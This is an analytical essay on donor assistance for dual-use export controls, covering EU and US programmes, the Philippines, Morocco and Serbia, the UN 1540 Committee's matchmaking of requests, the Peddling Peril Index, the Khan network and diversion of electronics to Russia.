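Joint projects are a good sign, but nobody appears to have checked whether officials now attend fewer duplicate courses. The University of Liège helped to design the new method, helps to deliver P2P and co-organised the meeting that produced Michel and Lehofer's volume, so the volume's praise for the redesign is not independent. Its criticism of the earlier programmes is more convincing, since many contributors had worked on those programmes.

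### One partnership, step by step

Suppose the port state from the earlier example asks for help after the six pumps have passed through its warehouse. Its partnership with a donor might take the following steps, although in practice the steps overlap and some governments follow a different order.

The donor's experts begin with a needs assessment. They interview ministries, customs and the police, read the existing laws and ask what other donors have done. A smaller American programme, run by the Energy Department, grades a country's licensing on a five-level scale of vulnerability. At level 5 a country has no licensing authority or control list, and at level 1 competent officials assess risks systematically against an up-to-date list. The port state starts at level 5. Partnerships often stall at this stage because the foreign ministry accepted the visit out of politeness and nobody more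 senior wants controls.

Next, the two sides agree a roadmap that sets out the work and the accompanying training. Expertise France's *European Union “Partner-to-Partner” Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods* describes a shared set of training materials, from online lessons for beginners to exercises in which officials work through a fictional case. A roadmap can lose its backers in an election or a reshuffle. It may also depend on two or three committed officials, as Croatia's reforms did, and slow down when one of them retires. The EU's contracts with its implementers have typically lasted one to three years, which is less time than most countries need to pass a law.

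Drafting the law is usually the slowest step. The port state's law has to cover re-export, transit and brokering as well as direct exports, or the trading firm could move the next pumps the same way. Foreign lawyers can supply a model law and comment on drafts, but they cannot settle which ministry will issue licences, and agencies often defend the powers they already have. Valerie Lincy of the Wisconsin Project, an American non-governmental organisation that trains export control officials, adds that governments hoping to grow through exports are reluctant to restrict them.

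The control list is easier, because the port state can copy the EU's. Someone still has to translate hundreds of technical entries, have specialists check them and repeat the work whenever the EU updates its list. Countries often neglect the updates; in 2014, Serbia was still using EU lists from 2009. Michel and colleagues recommend that parliament let the executive amend the list, so that adding an item such as a pump does not require a new law.

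A licensing office then has to judge applications. Its staff need to know enough chemistry to question an order for corrosion-resistant pumps, and they need information about the buyer from the police and intelligence services. New offices tend to lack expertise and budget. Agencies that distrust each other may also refuse to share information, and donors can do little about this beyond arranging meetings between them.

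Customs officers at ports learn to recognise listed goods, check them against their papers and call a specialist when in doubt. Many already know how to catch smugglers, but listed goods such as pumps are harder to spot because they look ordinary and arrive with a plausible invoice. Training stalls when the port has no equipment to practise on, or when the same officers are sent on successive courses. The US programme, EXBS, combines border security with export controls. According to Viski, the EU ran them as separate, largely uncoordinated projects.

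The office also has to find the companies that trade in listed goods and persuade them to check their own customers. Larger firms can set up an internal compliance programme, a set of rules for screening buyers, keeping records and reporting doubts. These programmes cost money, so most firms will want something in return, and many governments offer a licence that covers several shipments or customers. Serbia issued only individual licences, and its companies had little motivation to set up compliance programmes.

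The last step is to investigate and prosecute violations. The port state cannot charge the trading firm with re-exporting the pumps without a licence until it has a law that requires one, a list that includes the pumps and an office that could have issued it. Even then, licensing officials have to hand over evidence that police and prosecutors can use. Police and prosecutors may know customs fraud well but may never have had to prove that someone misdescribed a pump to hide its buyer. A delay at any earlier step delays this one, and a country can have a complete set of laws for years before a case reaches court.

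### The Philippines

The Philippines took about fifteen years to get from its first official consultations to licensing exports. Janice Sacedon-Dimayacyac, the director of its licensing office, describes the process in a chapter of the volume edited by Michel and colleagues. The EU funded that volume under P2P. The editors chose countries that could serve as examples to others, so less successful partners have probably taken longer or given up.

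In 2005 the Philippine government's special envoy on transnational crime began consulting other agencies about an export control law. Legislators filed bills in 2009, 2010 and 2013, and the second attempt ended in deadlock. The matter became more urgent in 2012, when two men were arrested in the Philippines who were linked to a network that supplied nuclear-related goods to a country under UN sanctions. The government also had a commercial reason to act, because the country exported large quantities of semiconductors and electronics and wanted to match trading partners that already had controls.

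The president's legislative office then consulted the ministries again and completed a compromise bill in January 2015. It became the Strategic Trade Management Act on 13 November 2015. The act covers exports, imports, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with services such as brokering and finance.

The law still needed detailed rules and a control list. A committee started work in 2016 and spent nearly two years drafting the rules, after comparing the systems of the EU and countries such as Japan, Singapore and the United States. It took the military and dual-use parts of its list from the EU and added a third part for goods the Philippines wanted to control for its own reasons. The national council for strategic trade approved the rules and the list in August 2017. Collecting signatures from 14 cabinet members took another year, partly because departments disagreed about overlapping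 powers. The government published both on 25 September 2018.

The Strategic Trade Management Office began applying the law in 2019 and started the export phase in 2020. A company must first register, which takes up to 30 days unless the office needs more information. It can then apply for a two-year licence for one customer or a five-year licence for several customers or countries. The broader licence requires an internal compliance programme, which gives Philippine companies an incentive to set one up that Serbian companies lacked.

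Licensing officers check what the item is, whether the stated use makes sense and who the buyer is, then enter their findings in a risk matrix. The office approves low-risk applications on normal conditions and medium-risk ones on special conditions. It refers high-risk cases to a committee of several agencies and refuses those rated extreme. The law's catch-all clause also lets the office control exports of goods that are not on the list. It used the clause for small Philippine-made servomotors after they turned up in drones in conflict areas.

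This is a working licensing office, but the system around it was still incomplete when the volume appeared in 2024. Controls were scheduled for transit and transshipment in 2024, re-export in 2025, brokering and other services in 2026, and imports in 2028. Under that plan, a shipment of pumps passing through a Philippine port would not generally have needed a licence until 2024, nineteen years after the first consultations. Sacedon-Dimayacyac writes that her office can refer a criminal case to the police or customs, and from there to prosecutors, but she mentions no case that has reached prosecutors.

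She credits P2P, EXBS and Japan's trade ministry with helping to start and support the process, but doesn't say how much each contributed or when each began. Their influence is easiest to see in the control list and the rules, where the committee had foreign models to copy. The longest delays came in Congress and the cabinet, and more training for officials would probably not have shortened them. P2P has continued to help since the office opened, working with the Philippines on identifying dual-use goods, enforcing the law and assessing the risk that its banks finance weapons programmes.

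### Morocco and Serbia

Morocco and Serbia also had help from both programmes, and each took a different route.

| | Philippines | Morocco | Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2005 | Early 2000s, with a commission of ministries and agencies from 2010 | 2003 |
| Law | 2015 | 2020 | 2005, replaced for dual-use items in 2013 |
| Control list | 2018, largely the EU's | In preparation in 2024, with the EU's as the model | The EU's, now updated yearly |
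| Licences | For one or several customers, plus general licences | The same three types, set out in law | For one transaction at a time, until a new law takes effect |

Serbia moved faster than the Philippines and Morocco, neither of which had a comparable incentive. It wants to join the EU, and candidates have to bring their laws into line with the EU's. Serbia must send its draft laws to the Commission for comment, and EU experts helped to write the 2013 act. Moving quickly did not guarantee good laws, however. Serbia's first law, passed while the country was in a loose union with Montenegro, worked poorly because the union's central ministries had little power to enforce it. The government also adopted both that law and the 2013 act without consulting industry.

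Morocco started early but took about twenty years to adopt a law, twice as long as the Philippines. To issue a licence, the trade ministry needs the agreement of a commission that represents a dozen ministries and agencies, and the whole procedure can take up to 45 working days. When the Moroccan chapter was written, the commission was still drawing up the control list, so exporters did not yet have a list of the goods the law covered. The European Union has since reported that Morocco has completed its legal framework and is applying it.

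Serbia has good export controls but had not joined all the regimes when the volume appeared. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in April 2013, but its application to the Wassenaar Arrangement had been pending since 2009. It answered the Australia Group's questions in December 2018 and had heard nothing more. The Commission supported all of Serbia's applications, but a donor can only help a country meet the criteria.

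## How Resolution 1540 matches requests for help with donors

The EU and the United States choose which countries they help. A government that they do not choose, or that would rather not depend on either, can ask the United Nations for help. Resolution 1540 created a Security Council committee to monitor how states carry out the resolution. The committee passes requests for help to governments and organisations that have offered assistance.

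### The committee and its records

The 1540 Committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council, and any one of them can block a decision. Its mandate runs until 30 November 2032. A Group of Experts with nine posts reviews states' measures, tracks requests for help and visits governments that invite it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) organises much of the training and has its own coordinators for Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

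The committee has four main ways of finding out what a country has and lacks:

- National reports are governments' own accounts of their laws and enforcement. By November 2025, 185 UN members had submitted a first report and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).
- Matrices are tables that set a country's measures against each duty in the resolution. The part on export controls covers the law, the licensing authority and the control list.
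- Voluntary action plans set out what a government intends to do next. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted 48 plans, counting updates.
- Points of contact are the officials who deal with the committee on their government's behalf. By March 2026, 157 states had named one, as Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes.

A country can appear in all four and still have weak controls. Liberia is among the 185, but its latest report dates from 2013, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). Some points of contact are diplomats at UN missions in New York, who may know little about the customs service at home.

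The Security Council encouraged the committee to produce technical reference guides in November 2022, and the committee adopted the first, on export controls, in September 2025. The guide is voluntary and covers laws, licensing authorities and control lists. The port state from the earlier example could use it as a starting point without needing a donor.

### One request, from template to delivery

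If the port state wants a re-export law and training for its customs officers, it would apply under procedures that the 1540 Committee adopted in November 2024 to replace a 2018 version. Members had discussed a draft as early as August 2023, according to the committee's meeting summaries. The chair said the revision was meant to speed up telling donors about requests, processing their replies and delivering the help.

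The port state first decides what kind of help it needs. UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, described the two options shortly before the revision. The committee and its experts can directly help a government write a national report, an action plan or the request itself. The port state needs the other option, "matchmaking", in which the committee looks for somebody else to provide legal drafting, equipment or training.

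Officials in the requesting state then fill in a template describing the help they want and its purpose, the relevant paragraph of the resolution, and any related assistance they have already received. A request can stall before it reaches New York, because the foreign ministry may not know what customs needs, and customs may not agree with the trade ministry about who should run the new system. The experts will help with the form by email.

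The port state's UN mission sends the request to the committee's chair with a diplomatic note. A government can also include a request in its national report or action plan. The committee publishes requests on its website, which helps donors find them but also lets anyone else, including smugglers, see which controls the country lacks.

Next, the committee passes the request to possible donors. Its 2010 procedures allowed one week for this, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). The experts can look for a match in a public list of providers, which in late 2025 contained 46 states and 20 organisations. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism has been a registered provider since 2019, according to its statement to the committee's open briefing (UNOCT, 2025).

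Each donor decides whether to accept a request, and this is probably the step where requests are most likely to stall. A listed donor may have no money that year, or may work only on chemical safety or only in Africa. The committee cannot order anyone to help. If nobody accepts, the request stays pending while the experts look for other providers and report on its status. Under the 2026 work programme, the committee discusses the findings of those reports every six months.

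If a donor accepts, it agrees on the work with the port state. The work then faces the same obstacles as a bilateral partnership. The committee hears about progress partly from the requesting government.

As an example of the pace, Costa Rica was still writing its action plan after two workshops held eight months apart. The Organization of American States (OAS) led the first in August 2025, and UNODA organised the second in April 2026 with the committee and the OAS. Germany funded the second, which more than 40 participants from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions attended. Any new laws or training would come after the plan was finished.

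### What the figures count

In a June 2025 status report, the 1540 Committee counted 33 matchmaking requests from 24 states, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The committee separately counted 10 requests for direct help in the report, and an eleventh had arrived by August.

The chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, did not say whether the 33 requests were all still open or were a running total. In June 2024, UNICRI had counted 29: 14 from Africa, eight from the Asia-Pacific and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. The committee received four matchmaking requests during 2024 and none in the first half of 2025. If all four came after UNICRI's count, they would bring the total to 33, which would mean the committee took nothing off the list in a year.

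That would fit either a running total or a list of open requests if no case had been closed. The second seems more likely, because the committee has been handling requests since before 2010 and 24 states would be a very small number for the whole period. The reports also concern the status of requests, and a regional meeting in Washington in February 2026 went through the "pending" ones from Latin America and the Caribbean. The list may still include requests that donors have partly met.

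The chair did not say in his August, October or November 2025 statements how many requests had led to delivered help. Without that number, nobody outside the system can calculate a success rate or tell whether the 2024 revision made delivery faster.

The chair's figures for new requests also appear to conflict. On 6 August 2025 he said that no new matchmaking requests had arrived that year, but on 19 November he reported five new assistance requests in 2025. The November figure most likely included requests for direct help. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page supports this, because it shows that the committee published requests from Benin and Guatemala on 16 July, three weeks before the chair's August statement. Those two were probably requests for direct help, though they could have been matchmaking requests from 2024 that the committee published late.

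The figures may also cover different periods. On 29 October the chair had also given a figure of five, but for the time since October 2024 (1540 Committee, 2025). Madagascar's request went online on 13 January 2025, so it may have arrived in the last weeks of 2024. The November briefing may have repeated October's number and applied it to the calendar year, or a matchmaking request may have arrived after the August briefing. Under any of these explanations, the committee was receiving about five requests of all kinds a year.

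### Why so few governments ask

The number is low even though some states still need help. The committee's comprehensive review of November 2022 found that states had generally strengthened their measures since 2016. But some still lacked money, technical expertise, laws or the capacity to apply them, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The review is good evidence of need but weaker evidence that the committee's system meets it, because the committee was reviewing its own work. Few independent studies follow requests through to delivery.

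The best-supported explanation is that governments and donors have easier ways to find each other. The EU's global export control project alone has more than twice as many partners as the committee's list has states with matchmaking requests. A licensing office that already works with EU trainers or an adviser at the US embassy can ask them for help directly, without a form or a diplomatic note. Donors can also choose partners they know, and their own officials can see what the money bought.

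Countries also receive help through events that do not require matching a request with a donor. South Korea helped pay for a national workshop in Nigeria in April 2025 and for a course in Ethiopia for African points of contact. India and UNODA trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in February 2026. Singapore and the Philippines have reviewed each other's export controls. The number of requests therefore understates how much help countries receive under the resolution. The countries left on the committee's list may also be those that donors find least attractive, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

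Funding is also a problem because the committee acts as a clearing house and has no assistance fund of its own to pay for a project when no donor comes forward. UNODA has a trust fund, but it too has to look for sponsors. At donor meetings in late 2025 and early 2026, it presented three proposals: training for small island states, continued work by its Asia-Pacific coordinator, and an AI tool to help officials identify controlled goods. UN offices and regional coordinators who met in March 2026 described funding as increasingly scarce and competitive. The shortage better explains why requests go unanswered than why governments don't submit them, though a government that expects no answer has little reason to submit a request.

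The list of providers may also be out of date. In 2024 the committee asked every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers. By August 2025 two states and one organisation had done so. Some of the others may have had nothing to change, but a government cannot assume that all 46 states on the list are ready to help it.

There is less evidence that vague requests are to blame. The template requires detail, which suggests that donors had trouble with requests that lacked it, and the committee issued a new version in January 2025. But a country with no licensing office finds it hard to write a precise request, since it may not know which law or training it needs. The experts' help with drafting is most useful to such countries, if the experts can meet their officials.

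### The dispute over the experts

The committee considers the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, so a single member can stop the experts from attending a meeting. The United States wants this changed. At the committee's open consultations in 2022, it said the experts should be able to work "without having to seek individual approval for each and every action" and that no other body under the Security Council had such constraints.

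Russia wants the experts to act under the committee's strict direction. In March 2024 it warned that the committee's work could become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs, and said the committee must not take on "control and oversight functions". Many developing countries would recognise this worry, since an adviser who records gaps in a country's law could look like an inspector. However, the experts visit countries by invitation, and Russia's position also restricts their attendance at conferences where no country is under review.

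In August 2025 the United States accused Russia of keeping experts away from events, particularly those sponsored by Western countries or covering subjects such as synthetic pathogens, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. Britain complained that "unwarranted objections" from some members had kept the experts from outreach events. Russia replied that the committee must keep to its mandate, and in November it again opposed what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' role.

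The objections have not stopped outreach altogether. The committee took part in 32 outreach events in 2024 and 26 in 2025, and the late appointment of a chair in 2025 may explain some of this modest fall. But the totals leave out the events that experts missed, and an official who never meets an expert may not learn that the committee can help with a request. Travel restrictions probably reduce demand somewhat, though less than the availability of easier bilateral channels does.

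Disagreement also kept the committee from adopting a work programme for 2025, despite six revisions of the draft. The United States accused China of preventing consensus by promoting a false account of how export controls affect trade, and China rejected the charge. The chair for 2025 was not in place until 29 May. The committee again had no chair in March 2026, so the United States briefed the Council as that month's president.

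Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in August 2025 and still vacant in March 2026. The six remaining experts cover 193 countries, so they have less time to help with each request. The committee must agree before the posts can be filled. It agreed more easily on its 2026 work programme. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who works on the committee, told UNODA that the programme had needed only one draft, partly because Britain had left out subjects likely to cause disagreement.

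### The review due by December 2027

The Security Council has asked for another comprehensive review before December 2027. In December 2025 the committee agreed how to conduct it, and in 2026 it began updating the matrices and asked governments for new information by the end of May. The timetable has to allow for the expert vacancies and for slower translation after UN staff cuts. The previous review was planned for 2021 and came out on 29 November 2022, one day before the Council renewed the committee's mandate.

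Updated matrices will show which countries have adopted laws since 2022, but readers will be able to judge whether the matching system helped only if the committee also publishes when each request arrived, which donors saw it, whether any accepted and what they delivered. The experts already report to the committee on the status of requests, so much of this information should exist. Publishing it would need the consent of all fifteen members, including some donors whose refusals would become public.

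## Whether assistance has reduced diversion

Donors fund assistance so that fewer controlled goods reach weapons programmes, but the evidence that it has this effect is weak. Assistance programmes can show that they trained officials and that partner states adopted laws, but seldom that anyone enforces those laws, and hardly ever that diversion fell. Better records from the 1540 Committee would show only whether the assistance arrived.

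### Four levels of evidence

The port state from the earlier example could point to four kinds of result, listed here from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

1. Training delivered: a donor held a course on recognising listed pumps, and forty customs officers attended.
2. Laws adopted: parliament passed a re-export law, and the government published a control list.
3. Laws enforced: the licensing office refuses doubtful applications, customs officers open crates, and courts convict traders who lie about their customers.
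4. Diversion prevented: fewer pumps reach weapons programmes, counting those that smugglers now send through other ports.

Most programme reporting stops at the adoption of laws. The EU Global Threats programme, which publishes results for the EU's P2P work, says the achievements of its current global project include new partnerships, an updated law in Moldova and a survey of companies that trade in dual-use goods in Thailand. The programme comes closest to reporting enforcement when it says that Morocco now implements its legal framework, but it gives no number of licences refused or shipments stopped. It also reports that it helped Laos adopt its first law on dual-use trade in December 2023, though Laos then still needed the regulations to apply it. The programme's *Project 089*, on the Middle East, reports new control lists in "some partner countries" without naming them.

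Some reports on assistance cover only attendance. The EU Global Threats programme's *Advancing Women's Leadership in Strategic Trade Controls* (2026), for example, reports that a February 2026 conference on women's leadership in export controls brought together more than 50 experts from Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. Such a meeting may be worthwhile, but attendance figures do not measure what crosses the Kyrgyz border. The American programme, EXBS, counted countries that had "graduated". The Office of Management and Budget's current entry for the programme lists its aims and spending, but no results.

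Donors have some excuse, because prevented diversion is hard to observe. If a front company expects an inspection and never places its order, no record of the decision exists. Seizures are also hard to interpret. If customs officers find more illicit pumps after a training course, they may have become better at looking, or smugglers may be sending more. If they find fewer, the smugglers may have given up, found another port or learned to forge better papers. Governments also keep much of what they know about smuggling secret, and a diverted part may be discovered only years later, in a captured weapon or a raided factory.

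The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* finds little hard evidence on whether US export controls worked against the Soviet Union. The CIA was pessimistic about the controls and struggled to measure how much technology leaked. A 1979 congressional study found that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

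Donors have not always measured how well their own controls work, either. In July 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the State and Commerce departments for not assessing the effectiveness of their controls. If a government cannot tell how much diversion its own licensing prevents, it will have even more difficulty telling how much a training course prevented in another country.

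### What independent evaluators have checked

Auditors have examined parts of the assistance, but mostly how it was managed. In an audit from fiscal year 2015, the State Department's inspector general recommended that EXBS advisers monitor how recipients used the equipment the United States had given them, as existing policy required. The White House budget office had earlier praised the programme for this kind of oversight. The inspector general also recommended that the programme keep complete, central files on its work. The department carried out both recommendations, which should make later evaluation easier, but neither concerned the amount of smuggling.

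The State Department OIG (2026) returned to the subject with a review of the risk of fraud in American security assistance to Mexico, including EXBS training on border security. Even an honest, well-documented programme can train people who never get the chance to inspect suspicious shipments.

In 2018, the European Court of Auditors reviewed a related programme, the EU's network of centres against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It concluded that the network had helped to reduce those risks but that many challenges remained. The Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had fully carried out three of the court's six earlier recommendations. The review is mildly encouraging for EU assistance in general, but it can't replace an evaluation of P2P, because the centres cover much more than export controls.

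The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons programmes, has praised P2P. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *FATF Highlights EU P2P as a Global Leader in Countering WMD Proliferation* (2025), the task force recognised that P2P helps partners strengthen their controls and build skills. This praise concerns capacity rather than diversion, and it is reported by the programme that received it.

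### The Peddling Peril Index

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington, has tried to compare export control systems directly. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scores 200 countries, territories and other entities on 104 indicators. Of these, 88 add points, nine deduct them, five offer extra credit, and two are rounds of expert judgement that can raise or lower a score.

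The indicators fall into five areas, which carry different weights:

| Area | Maximum points | World average, as share of maximum | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% | Joining weapons treaties and the regimes |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% | Laws on exports, imports, transit and transshipment |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% | Inspecting cargo and tracking consignments |
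| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% | Meeting FATF standards |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | 42% | Ability to investigate, with deductions for breaches of sanctions on North Korea |

The gap between legislation and enforcement matches the complaint about programme reporting. Countries have earned nearly two-thirds of the available points for having laws, but well under half of the points for enforcing them.

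*The Peddling Peril Index* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2021) put the average score at 546 out of 1,300, up from 489 in 2019, and by the 2023 edition it had reached 579. Small changes in method make these averages hard to compare exactly, but the index also shows a rise when only unchanged indicators are counted.

Export control laws account for little of the recent improvement. The number of countries with a comprehensive law rose from 74 in 2019 to 76 in 2021 and was still 76 in 2023. The biggest gains between the last two editions were in financing controls and international commitment. Fifteen countries raised their financing scores by complying better with FATF standards. P2P has helped some partners comply, but so has pressure from FATF and banks.

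Neither edition separates assisted states from the rest, though individual partners have done well. The Philippines, for example, rose one place to 48th with 807 points, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines rises to 48th in Peddling Peril Index*.

The index classes 58 countries as transshipment risks with little to supply themselves, and the EU's global project lists 28 of them as partners. Fourteen of those 28 scored more than half the available points in 2023, compared with 11 of the other 30. The comparison is rough because the 30 include Cyprus and Malta, which are EU members, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which the EU has helped through other projects. The global project also began only in December 2023, as data collection for the index was ending. Many partners had received help before that, but the list reflects the EU's choice of partners at least as much as what its help achieved.

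A high score does not prove that there is less diversion either. Most indicators record laws, memberships and abilities, which assistance programmes set out to provide. If a donor helps the port state pass a re-export law, its score rises before anyone has stopped a shipment of pumps. Albright and colleagues nevertheless suggest that donors use changes in the score as an objective measure of success. That is reasonable for measuring the adoption of laws, but it would credit a programme with preventing diversion that it may not have prevented.

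Another difficulty is that the index draws on the 1540 Committee's matrices and on FATF evaluations, both of which contain a good deal of what governments report about themselves. Laws were checked against the original texts where possible. The index also draws on interviews with experts who had direct knowledge of more than 60 countries. Many of these experts had provided export control assistance or worked on such programmes, so some were in effect helping to assess their own work.

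The strongest warning against relying on the index's scores alone comes from its own chapter on Russia. In June 2022 the US Commerce Department and the Treasury's financial crimes unit named 18 places as common transshipment points for restricted goods bound for Russia or Belarus. On average, the 18 scored about 776, nearly 200 points above the world average, and they exceeded the world average in all five areas. Smugglers go where there is plenty of trade to hide in, and busy trading states also tend to have better-staffed customs services, so the pattern does not mean that good controls attract smugglers. But a buyer of listed pumps who relied on the score alone would have misjudged the risk of several ports.

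### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

A. Q. Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and sold its technology abroad. His best-documented customer, Libya, wanted gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed and need thousands of precisely made parts. Khan's network bought parts and had others made in countries where few officials would ask what they were for.

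Much of the business ran through Dubai, where B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled orders and payments. Tahir arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory near Kuala Lumpur, to make centrifuge components. The company said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. It shipped them to Dubai, and the network sent them on towards Libya. In October 2003 the German owners of the ship *BBC China*, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors found containers full of the parts.

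The route resembles the one the invented pumps took. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a comprehensive export control law, and the Malaysian police concluded that the factory had broken no law. The Malaysian government detained Tahir in 2004 under a security law that allowed detention without trial, and released him four years later.

Both countries then changed their rules. The United Arab Emirates adopted a federal law on controlled imports and exports in August 2007. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010 and began applying it the following year. The act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, so the factory's shipments would now need a licence.

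Albright and colleagues credit American pressure. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have let it label a country a "destination of diversion concern". Exporters would have needed licences for more goods going to that country, including non-sensitive ones, and would have faced more checks on their buyers. Albright and colleagues write that the department never had to finish the rule because the countries it was considering created export control systems first.

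The timing supports this explanation better for the Emirates, which acted six months after the draft rule appeared, than for Malaysia, which took three years. Both governments had other reasons to act. The scandal had embarrassed them, Resolution 1540 had made export controls a legal duty in 2004, and the Emirates wanted to import nuclear reactors. The paper cites the draft rule but offers no evidence from either government about its reasons for legislating.

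Assistance to Malaysia and the Emirates is easier to trace after they passed their laws than before. Between 2021 and 2024, P2P brought European specialists to Malaysia to help it apply and enforce its act and identify dual-use goods. The EU's Middle East project aims to cooperate with the Gulf states, including the Emirates. Foreign lawyers may also have helped draft the laws, but the threat of slower imports gave both governments a commercial reason to want a law.

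Some wider evidence suggests that pressure affects what third countries sell. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (2021) uses data on dual-use trade between pairs of countries since the end of the Cold War. It finds that other countries' dual-use exports were lower to countries under US sanctions that stigmatised them and signalled that selling them such goods would undermine American policy. This is an association, and a sanctioned country may also buy less because it has become poorer or riskier to deal with. The study does not test assistance, so it cannot show whether threats, training or both would work best.

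Intelligence work, the seizure at Taranto and Khan's televised confession in February 2004 broke up the network before the Emirates or Malaysia passed their new laws. The laws could have made it harder for a successor to use the same route, but nobody can count that kind of success. By 2023 the Emirates ranked 36th in the index with 899 points and Malaysia 40th with 882. In 2022 the Emirates had appeared on the American list of transshipment points for Russia.

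### Western electronics on the way to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned a wide range of electronics exports to Russia. Many of these goods still arrived through intermediaries. A US list of 18 transshipment points included the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

Trade statistics also suggest that diversion continued. Kazakhstan's recorded sales of advanced chips to Russia rose from thousands of dollars in 2021 to several million in 2022, and the Emirates' sales rose from under $2 million to more than $20 million. Türkiye exported roughly three times as much to Russia and Russia's neighbours in the first nine months of 2023 as in the same months of 2022, counting only the goods that Western governments consider most useful on the battlefield. European exports to Kyrgyzstan rose several-fold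 after the invasion, far more than its small economy was likely to absorb.

These figures are rough guides to diversion. Some of the extra imports stayed in the country, and some companies moved there from Russia and took their orders with them, which makes the figures overstate diversion. Customs records also miss goods that a trader declares for Kazakhstan but unloads in Russia on the way, which has the opposite effect.

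The four states had different histories of assistance:

- Kazakhstan had the longest EU partnership of the four. ISTC's *EU Kazakhstan launch second dual use goods export control project*, from an intergovernmental science centre, describes a pilot project that began in 2014 and led to a centre for identifying dual-use goods at Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Centre.
- Kyrgyzstan joined the follow-up project, which covered eleven countries. It now also falls within the EU's dedicated project for Central Asia.
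- The United Arab Emirates belongs to the group of Gulf states at which the EU aims its Middle East project. The project's published results do not show how much of the help the Emirates took up.
- Türkiye is not a partner in the EU's global project. It participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as Kazakhstan does, so it has had a vote on that group's rules.

Six of the eleven countries in the follow-up project appear on the American list of transshipment points: Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Countries where the EU ran training therefore helped to supply the Russian army with parts that the EU was trying to withhold. But all six lie on or near Russia's old trade routes and would probably have been on the list without the training, so their listing is weak evidence that the training failed.

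The governments concerned also reply that they never agreed to enforce other countries' sanctions. The UN has imposed none on Russia over the war, because Russia can veto them in the Security Council. Türkiye has said that it follows UN sanctions and has not joined the Western ones. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods normally move among the three without customs checks. BISI's *Central Asia's Foreign Policy Agenda* describes Central Asian states as trying to balance their ties with Russia and the EU, while the EU has threatened some of their banks and trade with sanctions.

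Resolution 1540 deals with weapons of mass destruction and does not oblige Kyrgyzstan to stop an ordinary chip from reaching the Russian army. Albright and colleagues point out that many of the goods Russia wanted were not on national control lists. A licensing officer in a state like Kyrgyzstan could therefore apply the law exactly as an EU trainer had taught it and still allow a lawful sale that the exporting country would consider diversion.

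This defence is weaker where a trader lied. A company that resells a German manufacturer's products after promising not to has deceived that manufacturer, whatever its own government thinks of sanctions. The defence also does not cover nuclear dual-use goods, which Türkiye and Kazakhstan have agreed to control. But it does mean that the flow of electronics to Russia is a poor test of programmes designed to keep weapons-related goods from proliferators, because that flow depends on a government's willingness to follow another state's foreign policy, which training in customs inspection does not provide. Efforts to stop AI chip smuggling could meet the same difficulty if the port state did not share the suppliers' reasons for the ban.

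Goods have also been diverted from or through states that need no assistance. The index's chapter on Russia lists Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United States because their dual-use goods turned up in Russian military programmes, and it names Estonia, Finland and Latvia as transshipment countries. All seven score above 950. To deal with the intermediaries, Albright and colleagues want supplier states to revive the 2007 approach, pairing draft designations with diplomatic contact and more technical help. Combining pressure with assistance would make it even harder to tell later which of them had worked.

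### A fair test, with invented numbers

A fairer test would compare assisted states with similar unassisted ones, before and after the help, and measure where goods ended up. Suppose supplier governments pick deliveries of listed items at random in ten port states that receive help and ten that do not, then visit the declared buyers a year later and count how many items are missing. All the numbers in this table are invented.

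| Missing items per 1,000 checked | Three years before the programme | When it begins | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten assisted states | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| Ten unassisted states | 50 | 50 | 45 |

After the programme began, missing items fell by 12 per 1,000 in the donor's partner states. They also fell by 5 per 1,000 in the unassisted states, perhaps because manufacturers everywhere had started to check their customers more carefully. The programme might therefore have caused a fall of 7 per 1,000, rather than the 12 that a donor looking only at its own partners would report.

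Most of that apparent effect may not be due to the assistance. In the three years before any help arrived, missing items had already fallen by 6 per 1,000 in the states the donors later chose, and had not fallen in the others. If that difference had continued, it would account for 6 of the 7 per 1,000, leaving an effect of 1. With ten states in each group, an effect that small could easily be due to chance.

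Donors' choice of partners can produce this pattern. They prefer governments that want export controls, answer letters and have a capable official in charge, and such governments would probably have improved somewhat on their own. The bias can also run the other way if donors pick the ports that worry them most, where smuggling is growing fastest. A useful programme there may only slow the growth, and so look like a failure compared with quieter ports.

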